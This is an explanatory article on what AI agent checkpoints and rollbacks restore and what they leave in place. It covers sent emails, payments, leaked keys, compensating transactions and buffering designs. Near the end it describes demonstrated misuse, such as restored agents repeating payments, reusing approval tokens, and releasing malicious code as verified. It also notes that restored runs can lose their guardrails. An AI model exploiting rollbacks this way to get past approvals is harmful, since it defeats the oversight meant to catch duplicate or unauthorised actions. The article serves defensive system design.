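# Side effects of AI agent actions that survive a rollback

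## What does a checkpoint restore, and what does it leave as it was?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, with a language model choosing each step. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. The software around the model then runs the tool, which might edit a file, execute a terminal command, or send a request to another company's service. The software returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step.

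Many agent products save checkpoints because long runs sometimes go wrong. A checkpoint is a saved copy of some part of the agent's state, such as the conversation, the files it works on, or the whole machine it runs on. A rollback, which products also call a restore, rewind or undo, returns the agent or its workspace to a checkpoint. Every checkpoint has a recovery boundary between the state it restores and everything it leaves as it is. An external effect is a lasting change that an agent's action makes beyond that boundary, such as a sent email, a payment or a post on a public website.

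An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not, and neither are most payments and messages. An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiving service treats a second request with the same key as a repeat and does not act again. LangChain's *durable execution*, a guide from a company that makes software for building agents, recommends such keys for steps that may run again after a failure. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, makes the same recommendation in *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* and adds that developers should compute the key from the operation's inputs, so that every retry carries the same one. These keys can prevent a repeated effect but cannot remove one that has already happened.

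### Three recovery boundaries

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, sorted twelve agent systems into three groups by what a rollback mainly restores. The first group saves the agent framework's own records, the second saves the files in a workspace, and the third saves a whole sandbox, meaning an isolated cloud computer with its own disk, memory and running programs.

LangGraph, a well-known framework (a software library for building agents), represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are model calls or tool calls. Its maker, LangChain, defines a checkpoint as a snapshot of the graph's state at each "super-step", a round in which all scheduled nodes run. The snapshot holds messages, intermediate results and the list of nodes to run next. Going back to a checkpoint leaves the original history intact, and changing the state there opens a new branch, according to LangChain's *Use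 time-travel*. When the graph resumes from a checkpoint, nodes before it keep their saved results and nodes after it run again, including any requests they make to outside services.

By default, CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, saves a checkpoint after each finished task. A restore rebuilds the team from the checkpoint file and skips the completed tasks. The company's list of what a restore does not bring back covers only code: certain callbacks (functions that run when an event occurs), hooks at the start and end of a run, and guardrails (checks on an agent's output) written as functions. A run can therefore resume without a check that it had before. The list does not mention effects on other systems.

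Google's Agent Development Kit lets a developer pick a past request and undo it along with every later one. According to Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, this rewind restores the state and saved artifacts of one session. It doesn't change data that belongs to the whole application or to the user across sessions. The feature also "does not manage external dependencies", so if a tool has changed an external system, the developer is responsible for restoring that system. The undone requests stay in the log for debugging and audit, but the software leaves them out of what it next sends to the model, so the model starts again without that information.

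None of these frameworks' checkpoints covers the project folder. Coding agents work mostly on files, and their checkpoints cover files instead. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each user prompt creates a checkpoint, and the user can later restore the code, the conversation or both. The software copies a file before one of the agent's own editing tools changes it. Shell commands such as `rm`, which deletes a file, and `sed -i`, which rewrites one in place, bypass those tools, so there is generally no copy to restore. Anthropic's developer documentation notes an exception for files that an editing tool had already changed in the main conversation. If the agent edits `config.py` with its editing tool and then uses the shell to delete `data.csv`, which no editing tool had changed, a rewind restores the old `config.py` but not `data.csv`. Checkpoints also miss edits by most subagents,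 which are helper agents that the main agent starts.

Other agents close this gap in other ways. Cline, an agent that runs inside a code editor, keeps a second Git repository beside the project's own. (Git is the standard tool for recording versions of code, and a repository is one such record.) According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, the software saves the project's files there after every tool use, including shell commands, so it does not matter which tool made a change. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, also uses a hidden Git repository, but takes its snapshots before file edits and before shell commands that it recognises as destructive. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the feature is off by default, and a normal rollback restores only files that Hermes itself changed, to avoid overwriting the user's own edits. It also undoes the last turn of the conversation.

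The sandbox boundary is the widest of the three. E2B rents out cloud sandboxes, and its *Sandbox snapshots* describes a snapshot that captures both disk and memory, so programs that were running resume. E2B also offers a snapshot that saves only the disk and restarts the machine. To roll back, the developer starts a new sandbox from the snapshot. The original keeps running, so the developer should also stop it, or its programs may go on acting. E2B suggests taking a snapshot before a risky step such as a database migration. This works if the database is on the sandbox's own disk, but a database on another server stays migrated after the rollback.

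Some products can restore more than one kind of state. Replit hosts applications as well as the agent that builds them, and it can include the development database in a rollback because it runs that database too. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the development database unchanged unless the user selects this option, and the production database, which real customers use, needs a separate procedure.

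| System | What a rollback restores | What its maker lists as left out |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, from LangChain | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | No list, but a warning that later requests to outside services run again |
| CrewAI, from CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, agent memory, configuration | Some callbacks, guardrails written as functions, start and end hooks |
| Agent Development Kit, from Google | State and artifacts of one session | Application-wide and user-wide state, external systems |
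| Claude Code, from Anthropic | Files changed with its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Changes by shell commands, most subagent edits, most edits from outside the session, symlinked and hard-linked files |
| Cline, from Cline | Project files, task history, or both | None listed |
| Hermes, from Nous Research | Project files that Hermes changed, plus the last conversation turn | Files over 10 MB, folders with more than 50,000 files, nested repositories, work inside containers |
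| E2B, from E2B | Disk and memory, in a new sandbox | Open network connections |
| Replit, from Replit | Files, conversation, configuration; the development database on request | The production database |

Wu and colleagues measured how often the narrower boundaries matter. They ran 347 benchmark tasks, mostly terminal and database work, on each of five systems and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. They then checked whether any internal state that later steps needed came back in a different version from the one at the checkpoint. This happened in 328 of 347 runs on CrewAI, 300 on LangGraph, 284 on Cline, 254 on Hermes and none on E2B. The counts are high partly because the definition is broad, covering any state that could alter the task's outcome if changed. E2B has no automatic snapshot schedule, so the researchers had to choose one, and they picked the generous option of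 a snapshot after every tool call. They do not present the figures as a security ranking. Still, the gap between some 70 to 95 per cent and zero is too wide for those choices to explain, and a whole-machine snapshot clearly restores the machine.

Saving several kinds of state creates a smaller problem, because the restored parts may not match. Cline and Claude Code let the user restore files without the conversation, or the conversation without the files. If an agent patches a file, tests it and records "tests passed", restoring only the files can leave the unpatched file on disk alongside that record. In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues found mismatches between saved components in 249 runs on Cline, 240 on Hermes and none on the other three systems.

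### An old state in the present world

The authors of the study describe a rollback with a small formal model, which also shows why E2B's clean result stops at the edge of the sandbox. An agent system consists of several components, such as the conversation, the workspace and a running tool, and each moves through its own series of states. A checkpoint saves the states of some of them. Everything beyond the agent system, including mailboxes, payment systems and remote databases, is the outside world, W. Let c be the time of the checkpoint and r the later time of the rollback. In slightly simplified notation, the agent resumes from

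X = ( S(c), R, W(r) )

S(c) is the state, at time c, of the components the checkpoint covers. R is the state of the internal components it does not cover, which may still be in their latest state, restarted from scratch, or rebuilt from some other source. W(r) is the outside world as it is now. The combination X may never have existed during the original run.

The outside world also changes without any action by the agent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a list of current employees who should receive confidential documents. An employee leaves, and a rollback restores the old list. The agent then sends the next documents to someone who no longer works there, although the checkpoint was accurate when the software saved it.

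A larger checkpoint moves components from R into S(c). Once it covers every internal component, R is empty, but W(r) remains. The experiments are consistent with this. In 55 runs, E2B restored every internal component intact, but the sandbox depended on something external that had changed since the snapshot. The benchmark tasks rarely used external services, so this count is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in an office, where sending messages and making payments are routine.

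Computer scientists faced the same difficulty decades earlier, in systems of several computers that exchange messages. If computer A sends a message to computer B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint older than the message, then B has received a message that A's restored state has no record of sending. No correct run could produce that combination of states. The usual repair is to roll B back too, to a point before the message arrived.

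That repair works only if the receiver can also roll back. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives two examples of receivers that cannot, a printer that has printed a character and a cash machine that has handed over money. The survey models all such receivers as a single "outside world process", which never fails and cannot roll back or take part in recovery. If the receiver cannot return to the time before a message, the sender must not return there either. Before a system releases any output, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends that output, whatever fails afterwards. Researchers call this the output commit problem, which the survey credits to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini. Meeting this requirement can delay output, because the system may have to hold each output until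 it has safely stored the necessary records.

Under Strom and Yemini's test, a system has recovered correctly if its internal state agrees with what outsiders saw it do before the failure. Crash recovery can pass this test because it aims to return the system to where it had been. A user who rolls back an agent usually wants a state from before a mistake, and this conflicts with the test if the agent has already sent the mistake to somebody, as it may have. The more exactly a snapshot returns the agent to the moment before it sent an email, the less the agent's state agrees with the email in the recipient's inbox. Saving more of the machine makes the restored parts more consistent with each other, but not with that email.

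### The example run

The following run is invented, and later sections return to it. A company uses an agent for coding and office work. At 10:00 the software saves a checkpoint of the agent's conversation and its entire sandbox, which is more than most of the products above would save. Over the next twelve minutes, the agent does the following.

1. It edits several files in the project folder.
2. It commits the edits and pushes the commit, that is, copies it to a public repository on a hosting service. One of the files contains a cloud key, a secret string that lets anyone who has it use the company's account with its cloud provider. The push starts an automated pipeline, which builds the code and publishes it as a package that other developers can install.
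3. It emails 3,200 customers a notice with a wrong price. The notice includes a link to an online spreadsheet with the names and addresses of 480 people, and anyone with the link can open it.
4. It posts the same notice, with the same link, on the company's public blog.
5. It pays a supplier $4,800.

At 10:12 the operator, the person in charge of the agent, sees the wrong price and restores the 10:00 checkpoint.

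Inside the boundary, the restore works as intended. The project files and the programs in the sandbox return to their 10:00 state. The sandbox's copy of the Git history no longer contains the commit, and the conversation ends at 10:00.

Outside it, nothing has moved:

- The commit is still in the public repository, and the cloud key in it still works.
- The package is still available for other developers to install.
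- The 3,200 emails are in the customers' inboxes, and the link in them still opens the spreadsheet.
- The blog post is still public.
- The supplier still has the $4,800.

A narrower checkpoint would have changed the first list but not the second. Cline or Hermes would restore the files, but the commit would also remain in the project's local Git history, because both keep their snapshots in a separate repository and leave the project's own untouched. With LangGraph, CrewAI or Google's kit, even the edited files would keep their new contents.

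The restored conversation no longer contains the agent's own account of the push, the emails, the post and the payment. Unless the software kept a log elsewhere, the operator has to work out what happened in those twelve minutes from the repository, the mail server, the blog and the bank account. An agent that resumes from 10:00 with the same instructions may also carry them out again, as Wu and colleagues showed with a duplicate payment.

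## What can "undo" mean for an action that has reached the world?

Inside the recovery boundary, undoing an edit is simple, because the software has the old version of the file and can put it back. Outside it, other people and companies hold the state that the action changed. "Undo" can then mean anything from discarding an email that never left to closing a link that strangers have already opened. There are five cases:

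- An action is *held back* if the software stores it instead of carrying it out, and later discards it. It never becomes an external effect, so there is nothing to repair.
- An effect is *recallable* if the person or company behind it can withdraw it for a limited time. Deleting a chat message a minute after posting it is an example.
- An effect is *compensable* if a new action can offset it. Such an action is a compensation: a refund offsets a payment, and a correction offsets a wrong statement. The original action still happened, and whatever remains after the compensation is the residue.
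- An effect is *containable* if nobody can offset it but somebody can limit further harm. Revoking a leaked key is containment, because it stops later use of the key but not what a thief has already done with it.
- An effect is *final* if no available step changes anything. Someone who has read a confidential list cannot be made to forget it.

One action can have effects in several classes, and an effect can change class over time. An email to the wrong person is held back while it waits in a queue and may be recallable for a short while after that. Once the recipient has read it, the disclosure of its contents is final.

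How fully an action can be undone depends partly on who holds copies of the result and whether another party must agree to the reversal. If a company deletes a page from its own site before anyone has visited it, the undo is complete, but the company cannot delete a copy on someone else's computer. A company can cancel its own scheduled message, but it needs a supplier's cooperation to get a refund. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a rewind feature for agents, warned that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own control are harder to undo.

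The length of an undo window matters because somebody has to notice the mistake before it closes. Thirty seconds is enough for a person who spots a typo while pressing "send", but not for an operator who first looks at an agent's work ten minutes later. It also matters whether anyone has acted on the effect. A correction may fully repair a wrong price that nobody has read, but a customer who has already ordered at that price may expect the company to honour it.

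Some agent systems divide actions only into reversible and irreversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent for security teams that may take reversible actions on its own, such as isolating an email, but needs a human's authorisation for irreversible ones, such as wiping data. The agent must also write a reversal script for every action it proposes. *SENTINEL-RL* classes cutting off a live session as reversible, although the user may lose unsaved work that no script can restore. That action is compensable with residue, a category the two-way division lacks.

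### Real actions and sagas

Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect (the transaction commits) or all disappear (it aborts). Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) divides the actions in a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, are ones the system can and must undo if the transaction aborts. Real actions are ones nobody can undo, and Gray's examples include operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings.

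Gray's rule was to defer real actions until the transaction commits. Until then, the system only logs the intended actions. It performs them from the log after the commit, or never if the transaction aborts. Each action has a name, such as a sequence number, so that the system can discard duplicates if it crashes and restarts. Agent systems built 45 years later use much the same design, with an idempotency key in place of the sequence number.

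Gray also counted the commit as a real action. After a transaction commits, the only way to change its effects is to run another, which he called a compensating transaction. For example, a company that has underpaid someone pays the difference. Accountants likewise leave a wrong entry in the books and add a correcting one.

Gray's harder example was a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels for a customer. Each airline or hotel treats its booking as a finished transaction, so if the customer cancels the trip, the agent cannot abort the bookings and has to compensate for them one by one. He proposed that each step return the name and inputs of its compensating transaction when it runs, and that the system log these. If no program could do the job, the compensation might just be a message to a human saying "Help, I can't handle this".

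*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) named this kind of sequence. The paper addresses long transactions, which hold database resources and delay shorter ones. A saga is a long transaction made up of a sequence of smaller transactions, between which other transactions can run. The database system guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions run to "amend" the partial result, which is a weaker guarantee than erasing it.

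The following trip, with invented prices, shows the difference. It is similar to the itinerary in Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers. An agent must carry out four steps for a customer with $2,000, and the third step fails.

| Event | What happens | Customer's money |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | $2,000 |
| Step 1 | The agent books a flight from Seattle to London for $600 | $1,400 |
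| Step 2 | It books a London hotel for $400 | $1,000 |
| Step 3 | It tries to book a flight home, but there are no seats | $1,000 |
| Step 4 | The agent never reaches this step, which is to email the itinerary to the customer | $1,000 |
| Compensation for step 2 | It cancels the hotel, which keeps a $50 fee | $1,350 |
| Compensation for step 1 | It cancels the flight, and the airline keeps a $100 fee | $1,850 |

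The saga worked as designed, but the customer has lost $150. The card statement shows two charges and two refunds, and the airline and the hotel still have the customer's details. While the agent held the seat, another traveller may have found the flight full and booked elsewhere. This can happen because each step of a saga takes effect as soon as it completes, so others can see and respond to it before the saga ends.

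Compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens a customer account and then places an order through it, closing the account first could leave no way to cancel the order. The agent should send any email last, because a sent email has no good compensation if a later step fails.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to whole agent runs. It defines a transaction so that, if the run fails, rollback and compensation "ensure that no invalid side effects remain". The missing $150 shows that compensation cannot always ensure this.

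### How compensations go wrong

A compensation is an ordinary action in the outside world, so it can fail like any other. It may also never run, because the software has no record that one is needed. In the trip, the airline clearly refused the third booking. But *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out that a response can time out after the service has already made the change. If this had happened at step 3, the customer might have a flight home booked that is missing from the agent's list of things to cancel.

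If a compensation fails halfway, the software has to retry it without applying any of its effects twice. Restate, a company that makes software for multi-step workflows, therefore tells developers in its documentation to make compensations idempotent.

Other people may also have changed the same data in the meantime. Suppose a shop has 10 lamps in stock, an agent orders 3 by mistake, and another customer then buys 2, which leaves 5. Restoring the count from before the agent's order would give 10, which ignores the 2 lamps the other customer bought. Adding back 3 gives the correct count of 8. Gray recommended this approach, in which the log records the size of a change instead of the old and new values. It works for additions and subtractions, but he wrote that no one knew how far it would generalise.

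The agent's authority to act may also have run out by the time it needs to reverse something. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, covers 435 works, of which only 27 offer any rollback mechanism. The survey found none that tested rolling back a tool's effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

Even a successful compensation can have side effects. When the agent cancels the hotel, the hotel's system may email the customer about a room they did not know they had, since the itinerary never went out. Microsoft's guide advises designing systems to avoid the need for compensation where possible.

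### Ways to hold an action back

The simplest way to avoid compensation is to have the agent draft the email and a person read and send it. Someone then has to review every message. With delayed sending, the software sends the message after a set time unless someone cancels it, which is how many "undo send" buttons work. A delay takes no effort when the message is fine, but it only protects against mistakes that someone notices in time.

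Restate's documentation describes services that let a caller reserve something, then confirm or cancel, and that usually cancel the reservation themselves after a timeout. Similarly, a card authorisation sets money aside on the customer's card, and the seller takes it only in a later step, the capture. If the airline and the hotel in the example had offered free reservations, the agent could have reserved everything first and confirmed only once it had a flight home. When the third step failed, it would have released two reservations and the customer would still have $2,000. The seat would have been unavailable to other travellers for a while, but that is a much smaller side effect.

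Buffering is the most general method. The software holds outgoing actions in a queue, often called an outbox, while the agent continues to work, then checks the run and releases or discards them. IT Brew reports a small version at a cleaning company, whose agent could overwrite good job records with bad ones. A consultant, CJ Combs, added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary buffer, where an employee can undo a mistake if the second agent flags a duplicate or another sign of overwriting.

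### Agent systems that undo or buffer

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for language-model agents that relied mainly on undoing, proposed that people judge an agent's actions by their results instead of approving each one beforehand. For this to be safe, the software needs a way to reverse each action. GoEX looks up the reverse call in a table and, if it finds none, asks the language model to write one. It then records whether the reversal worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once" for a given call. Even one error can do harm if the call deletes something important. GoEX also notes that knowing the name of the reverse call is not enough, because the call may need specific inputs, such as the number of Slack messages to delete.

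For databases, GoEX offers a choice between having the model write a reverse operation, which the software tests on a small mock database, and keeping the transaction open until the user accepts the result. An open transaction guarantees a clean reversal but can make other users wait. For email, which the paper acknowledges has no real undo, GoEX only limits which accounts the agent can use. The paper's main text gives no measurements of how often the model's reversals work.

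*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's external actions until the end of the task. Cordon sits between the agent and its tools. It applies file changes to a shadow copy of the workspace, which the agent can read as if the changes were real, and puts external actions in an outbox with their destination, contents, authorisation and idempotency key. It also records which results the agent used to produce later ones. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Each step looks harmless, but the record connects the key to the message. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the whole chain, then releases the actions, cancels them or asks a person.

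The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risk. An unprotected agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing tools stopped 14 in advance, noticed 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows to cover the kinds of multi-step risk that Cordon tracks, so the result shows that the mechanism works but does not predict its success rate in an ordinary office.

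Cordon added a modest delay in these tests. When a policy approved every request, the average task took 31.35 seconds with Cordon and 25.55 without it. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks were 24.6 to 27.9 per cent faster with Cordon, partly because it ended some risky runs early. These figures imply an approval wait of about 12 seconds, and a person reading the pending actions would often need longer. On subsets of two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

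Cordon covers only actions that pass through it. Once it has released an action, it handles any problem through audit or compensation. After a crash, it does not resend a released action unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and lets external actions happen immediately. The system saves the agent's files and running programs, and it passes calls to outside services through an intermediary that records how to reverse each one. For a database, it saves the original values of the affected rows in the same transaction that changes them. A rollback restores the local snapshot and applies the recorded reversals, so a report on the agent's disk and the remote database it describes return to their earlier state together. This made system and database administration tasks take 1 to 3 per cent longer.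 The small slowdown is encouraging, but databases are a favourable case because the old values are available and writing them back is usually enough.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long agent runs and the controls against them, Cordon depends on validation rules that detect the problem and on approval for the actions it releases, while Planarian depends on compensations that exist and succeed. The study also notes that most of this year's work in the area consists of preprints that have not been peer reviewed.

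### When the agent needs a real reply

Buffering works best when the agent does not need an answer. In Cordon's example, the Slack message is the last step, so nothing depends on the reply. Other actions return something the agent needs for its next step. An agent that creates a customer record needs the record's number before it can attach an invoice, and an agent that pushes code may need the test results to decide what to fix. If the software holds back a flight booking, the agent gets no confirmation number and does not learn whether there was a seat. The software could supply a made-up number, but then every later action that uses the number has to wait in the outbox too.

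An agent can try out changes to local files on a shadow copy, which behaves like the original, but it cannot make a shadow copy of an airline's booking system. Some services offer a dry run, which reports what a call would do without doing it, and GoEX suggests that more should. A dry run can show that a seat is free now, but it does not reserve the seat. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web agents that try out possible actions on a learned model of a website before they submit a form, since they cannot take a submitted form back. The model's simulated reply may differ from the website's real one.

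The remaining option is to divide the run into stages, and to check and release each stage's actions before the next begins. The agent then gets real replies, but if a later stage fails, it has to compensate for the actions already released, as in a saga. If a task depends on many replies, the stages become so short that buffering offers little protection.

Information can also go out of date while an action waits in the outbox. An agent may decide to publish a dataset because it has passed its checks, and the dataset may then fail a new check before the action is released. The software should therefore check again, at the moment of release, whether the reason for the action still holds. Blocking the action whenever anything has changed would be too strict, as Zheng and colleagues show with this example, because an audit note also changes the dataset's version number but doesn't make the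 dataset unsafe to publish.

### The example run

If the software in the example run had buffered the push, the emails, the blog post and the payment until the operator had checked them, the operator could have discarded all of them at 10:12. Buffering them was possible because none of these steps needed a reply from an earlier one. An automated check might have caught less than the operator. Rules like Cordon's, which trace secrets to outside destinations, could have caught the cloud key in the commit, but not the wrong price, which breaks no security rule. Someone would have had to compare it with the right price.

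The table shows where each effect stands when the operator restores the checkpoint.

| Effect | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commit in the public repository | Containable | The company can remove it, but anyone may already have copied it |
| Cloud key in the commit | Containable | Revoking the key stops later use but does not reverse earlier use |
| Published package | Containable | The company may be able to withdraw it, but developers who installed it still have it |
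| Wrong price in 3,200 emails | Compensable | The company can send a correction, but some customers may already have acted on the price, and a recall is unlikely to reach every inbox |
| Wrong price on the blog | Compensable | The company controls the page and can correct it, but not what readers have already seen or copied |
| Personal data of 480 people | Containable, and final for anyone who has seen it | Closing access to the spreadsheet stops new readers, but does not affect those who have already opened it |
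| Payment of $4,800 | Recallable or compensable | Some payment methods allow a short time to cancel, and after that the supplier usually has to agree to a refund |

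## Why can restoring a checkpoint make an agent repeat an action?

The operator in the example run restored the checkpoint because of a wrong price. The payment to the supplier was correct, so the operator has no reason to reverse it. The natural next step is to correct the price and let the agent carry on from 10:00 with otherwise unchanged instructions. The supplier then gets a second $4,800, as follows:

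1. At 10:00 the software saves the checkpoint. The conversation contains the instruction to pay the supplier's invoice and no record of a payment.
2. Some minutes later the agent sends the bank a payment request with a reference number that it has just made up. The bank transfers $4,800 and confirms. The conversation now contains the request, the reference number and the confirmation.
3. At 10:12 the operator restores the checkpoint, and all three disappear from the conversation. The bank's records do not change.
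4. The agent resumes, reads the instruction and finds no sign that it has paid.
5. It writes a new request with a new reference number. The bank has never seen this number, so it transfers another $4,800.

The agent and the bank each act correctly on their own records, but those records no longer match after the restore. Other steps repeat in the same way, and some repeats do more harm than others. The operator may want to send customers a second notice with the right price, but not to make a second payment.

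The same thing can happen without an operator, because agent frameworks also restore checkpoints after a crash or an error. LangGraph saves only between rounds of nodes, so if a node makes a payment and then fails before finishing, LangGraph runs the whole node again, including the payment. CrewAI's documentation describes a restore that skips completed tasks, but *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a formal study of how workflow software resumes, describes the restore as starting again from the first task with the restored state. If the study is right, a restore can also repeat the external effects of tasks that had already finished.

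### Why the bank does not recognise the second request

An idempotency key would stop the second payment if both requests carried the same one. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of agents that repeat actions, includes a simulated billing service modelled on the payment company Stripe. If a request has a known key and unchanged details, the service returns the original charge instead of creating another. If the details differ, it rejects the request. A second charge goes through only if the request has a new key.

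In the steps above, the agent made up one reference number before the restore and another after it. Ordinary programs can make this mistake too. The usual fix is to store the number, or key, before sending the request and read it back before retrying. This works after a crash if the software resumes from a save that includes the key. It fails after the operator's rollback because the agent stored the key after 10:00 and inside the recovery boundary, so the restore removes it.

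Computing the key from the request's inputs, as AWS recommends, requires no storage. An ordinary program produces the same inputs each time, so the key stays the same, but a language model writes the inputs again and may word them differently. Suppose the software computes the key from the payee, the amount and the payment note. If the agent writes "Invoice 2207, September" the first time and "Payment for invoice 2207" the second, the two keys will differ. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACRFence*, a study of security problems after a restore, that the standard protections all assume a caller will retry with an identical request. Language models can break this assumption even at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the model's most likely next piece of text, because rounding on graphics chips can vary from run to run.

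The second request may also differ from the first in more than its wording. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing a request's inputs, splitting it in two or switching to another tool. A restored agent could likewise pay the supplier in two instalments of $2,400, or by card instead of bank transfer. No key computed from the request would link these payments to the first one.

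Wu and colleagues measured how often the second pass differs. In the rollback experiments described in the first section, they ran the steps after the checkpoint three more times under the same conditions if those steps involved chance, such as a choice by the model. In 1,174 of the 1,735 runs (67.7 per cent), a repetition produced a different result that could change the task's outcome. This happened in 175 of 347 runs even on E2B, because a snapshot of the whole sandbox does not fix what the model will choose next. Most of these differences involved no outside service, so the figure is evidence that agents vary but does not measure how often they would make a payment twice.

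Agents are much more consistent when they can still see the first attempt. Li gave agents simulated services in which every action accepted a key. Some requests timed out while the service was still working on them, so a careless retry would create a duplicate. The agents retried 432 times with the original key and caused no duplicates. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt without a key, and 68 per cent of those caused a duplicate. The agents made up a new key in only two retries, both of which caused duplicates. This suggests that losing the record of the first attempt is a bigger problem than rewording the request, because an agent that can see its earlier key nearly always copies it.

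The wording of a prompt can lead some models to choose the wrong key after a timeout. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed agents the valid key alongside an invalid one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose the valid key every time.

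A retry can repeat an action even when it reuses the original key. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) used a script instead of a language model to issue a refund, fail at a chosen point and resume. They ran the same 42 scenarios on LangGraph and on Temporal, a system for long-running workflows, and got identical results. Retrying with a new key repeated the refund in 12 scenarios. Retrying with the original key repeated it in 9, where the service either had no duplicate detection or no longer stored the key. They built the scenarios to include such conditions, so these fractions are not failure rates. A key protects a retry only while the service stores it, so restoring a week-old checkpoint can repeat an action if the service has since deleted the key.

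### Experiments on restored agents

Zheng, Yang and colleagues collected at least 45 reports of unwanted tool effects from 12 agent frameworks and tools, ranging from one each for OpenHands and Vercel AI to eight or more for LangGraph. CrewAI users reported whole runs happening twice and emails being sent again, and users of the workflow tool n8n reported repeated charges after a retry. The researchers found none of the 12 that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once. Some reports concern other faults, so the counts are weaker evidence about restores. In one, Claude Code ran a tool again after the user had approved it, and in another, the undo feature in Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, reverted the work of unrelated agents. Popular frameworks also attract more bug reports.

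The group then tested restores directly by running Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and connecting it to a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service. The bank detected repeated transfers by their reference numbers. Each checkpoint came after the agent's preparatory checks and just before the irreversible action. The agent caused a duplicate in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one.

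The comparison is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but weaker evidence of how often they would occur elsewhere, because the sample is small and covers one model. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 70 per cent. The set-up also made a repeat likely, because each restore returned the agent to a point where the action was its next step. The test also does not distinguish between the two explanations above. If the agent makes up a new reference number after each restore, the bank will miss the repeat even if the rest of the request is identical.

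Wu and colleagues counted the runs of ordinary benchmark tasks in which an external effect survived the rollback but the restored agent had no record of it, so the agent could repeat the effect or lose track of it. They found 40 such runs out of 1,735 (2.3 per cent). Of these, 17 were on LangGraph, 11 on Hermes, 7 on CrewAI, 4 on Cline and 1 on E2B.

The figure is low mainly because these benchmark tasks rarely use outside services, so few runs contained an outside action that a rollback could hide. A manual check also showed that the automated search had missed about a tenth of the cases.

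### Approvals that work a second time

The company in the example run might require a manager's approval for a $4,800 payment. Software often represents such an approval as a token, a piece of data that the agent sends with its request and that should work only once. If a checkpoint is saved after the approval but before the payment, restoring it gives the agent the token back with no record of having used it.

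Whether the token works again depends on the server that checks it. Some servers verify only the token's cryptographic signature, which proves who issued it. Using a token does not change its signature, so these servers accept it again. Others keep a list of used tokens and reject the repeat. Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested both kinds in their simulated approval service. Reuse succeeded in 2 of 2 attempts when the server kept no record of used tokens, and failed in every attempt when it did. Two attempts is a small sample, but the result follows from how the servers work.

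A server's list helps only if it also survives the rollback. The same paper cites a bug report about HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a database snapshot.

In the example run, the checkpoint was saved before any approval, so the restored agent would have to ask for a new one. This may not stop the second payment either. The manager might mistake the new request for the first one and approve it, or the software might not ask the manager at all. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes approval services that track tokens but not the decisions behind them. When an agent asks again for something the user has already confirmed, such a service issues a new token for the old confirmation, so the payment goes through twice even though each token works only once.

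In 10,152 test runs, agents using models from three families faced 282 high-risk actions whose outcomes were left unclear. They proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 per cent of runs. The share was 58 per cent when the confirmation had gone missing and 24 per cent after a restart or a handover to another agent. When a service tracked only tokens, it issued a new one for all 4,036 repeated proposals. Two designs that recorded the confirmation itself, and how many uses it allowed, issued no new tokens.

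These designs have to recognise a reworded request as the same action. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent requests, rules written for each tool cut the share wrongly treated as different from 13.9 to 0.9 per cent, without treating any different requests as the same. However, someone has to write these rules for every tool.

Dishonest people can also exploit repeated payments and revived approvals. A payee gains from being paid twice, and an employee could use a revived approval for something the manager never agreed to. Both research groups demonstrated such misuse in test environments. In the three demonstrations by Wu and colleagues, an agent released malicious code as verified, set up mail forwarding on a real mailbox instead of a test one, and made the duplicate payment mentioned in the first section on a single approval. All three relied on the rollback working as designed, so none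 required tampering with a checkpoint. Duplicate payments are hard to spot because each has its own reference number and looks normal in the bank's records.

### Saving before or after the action

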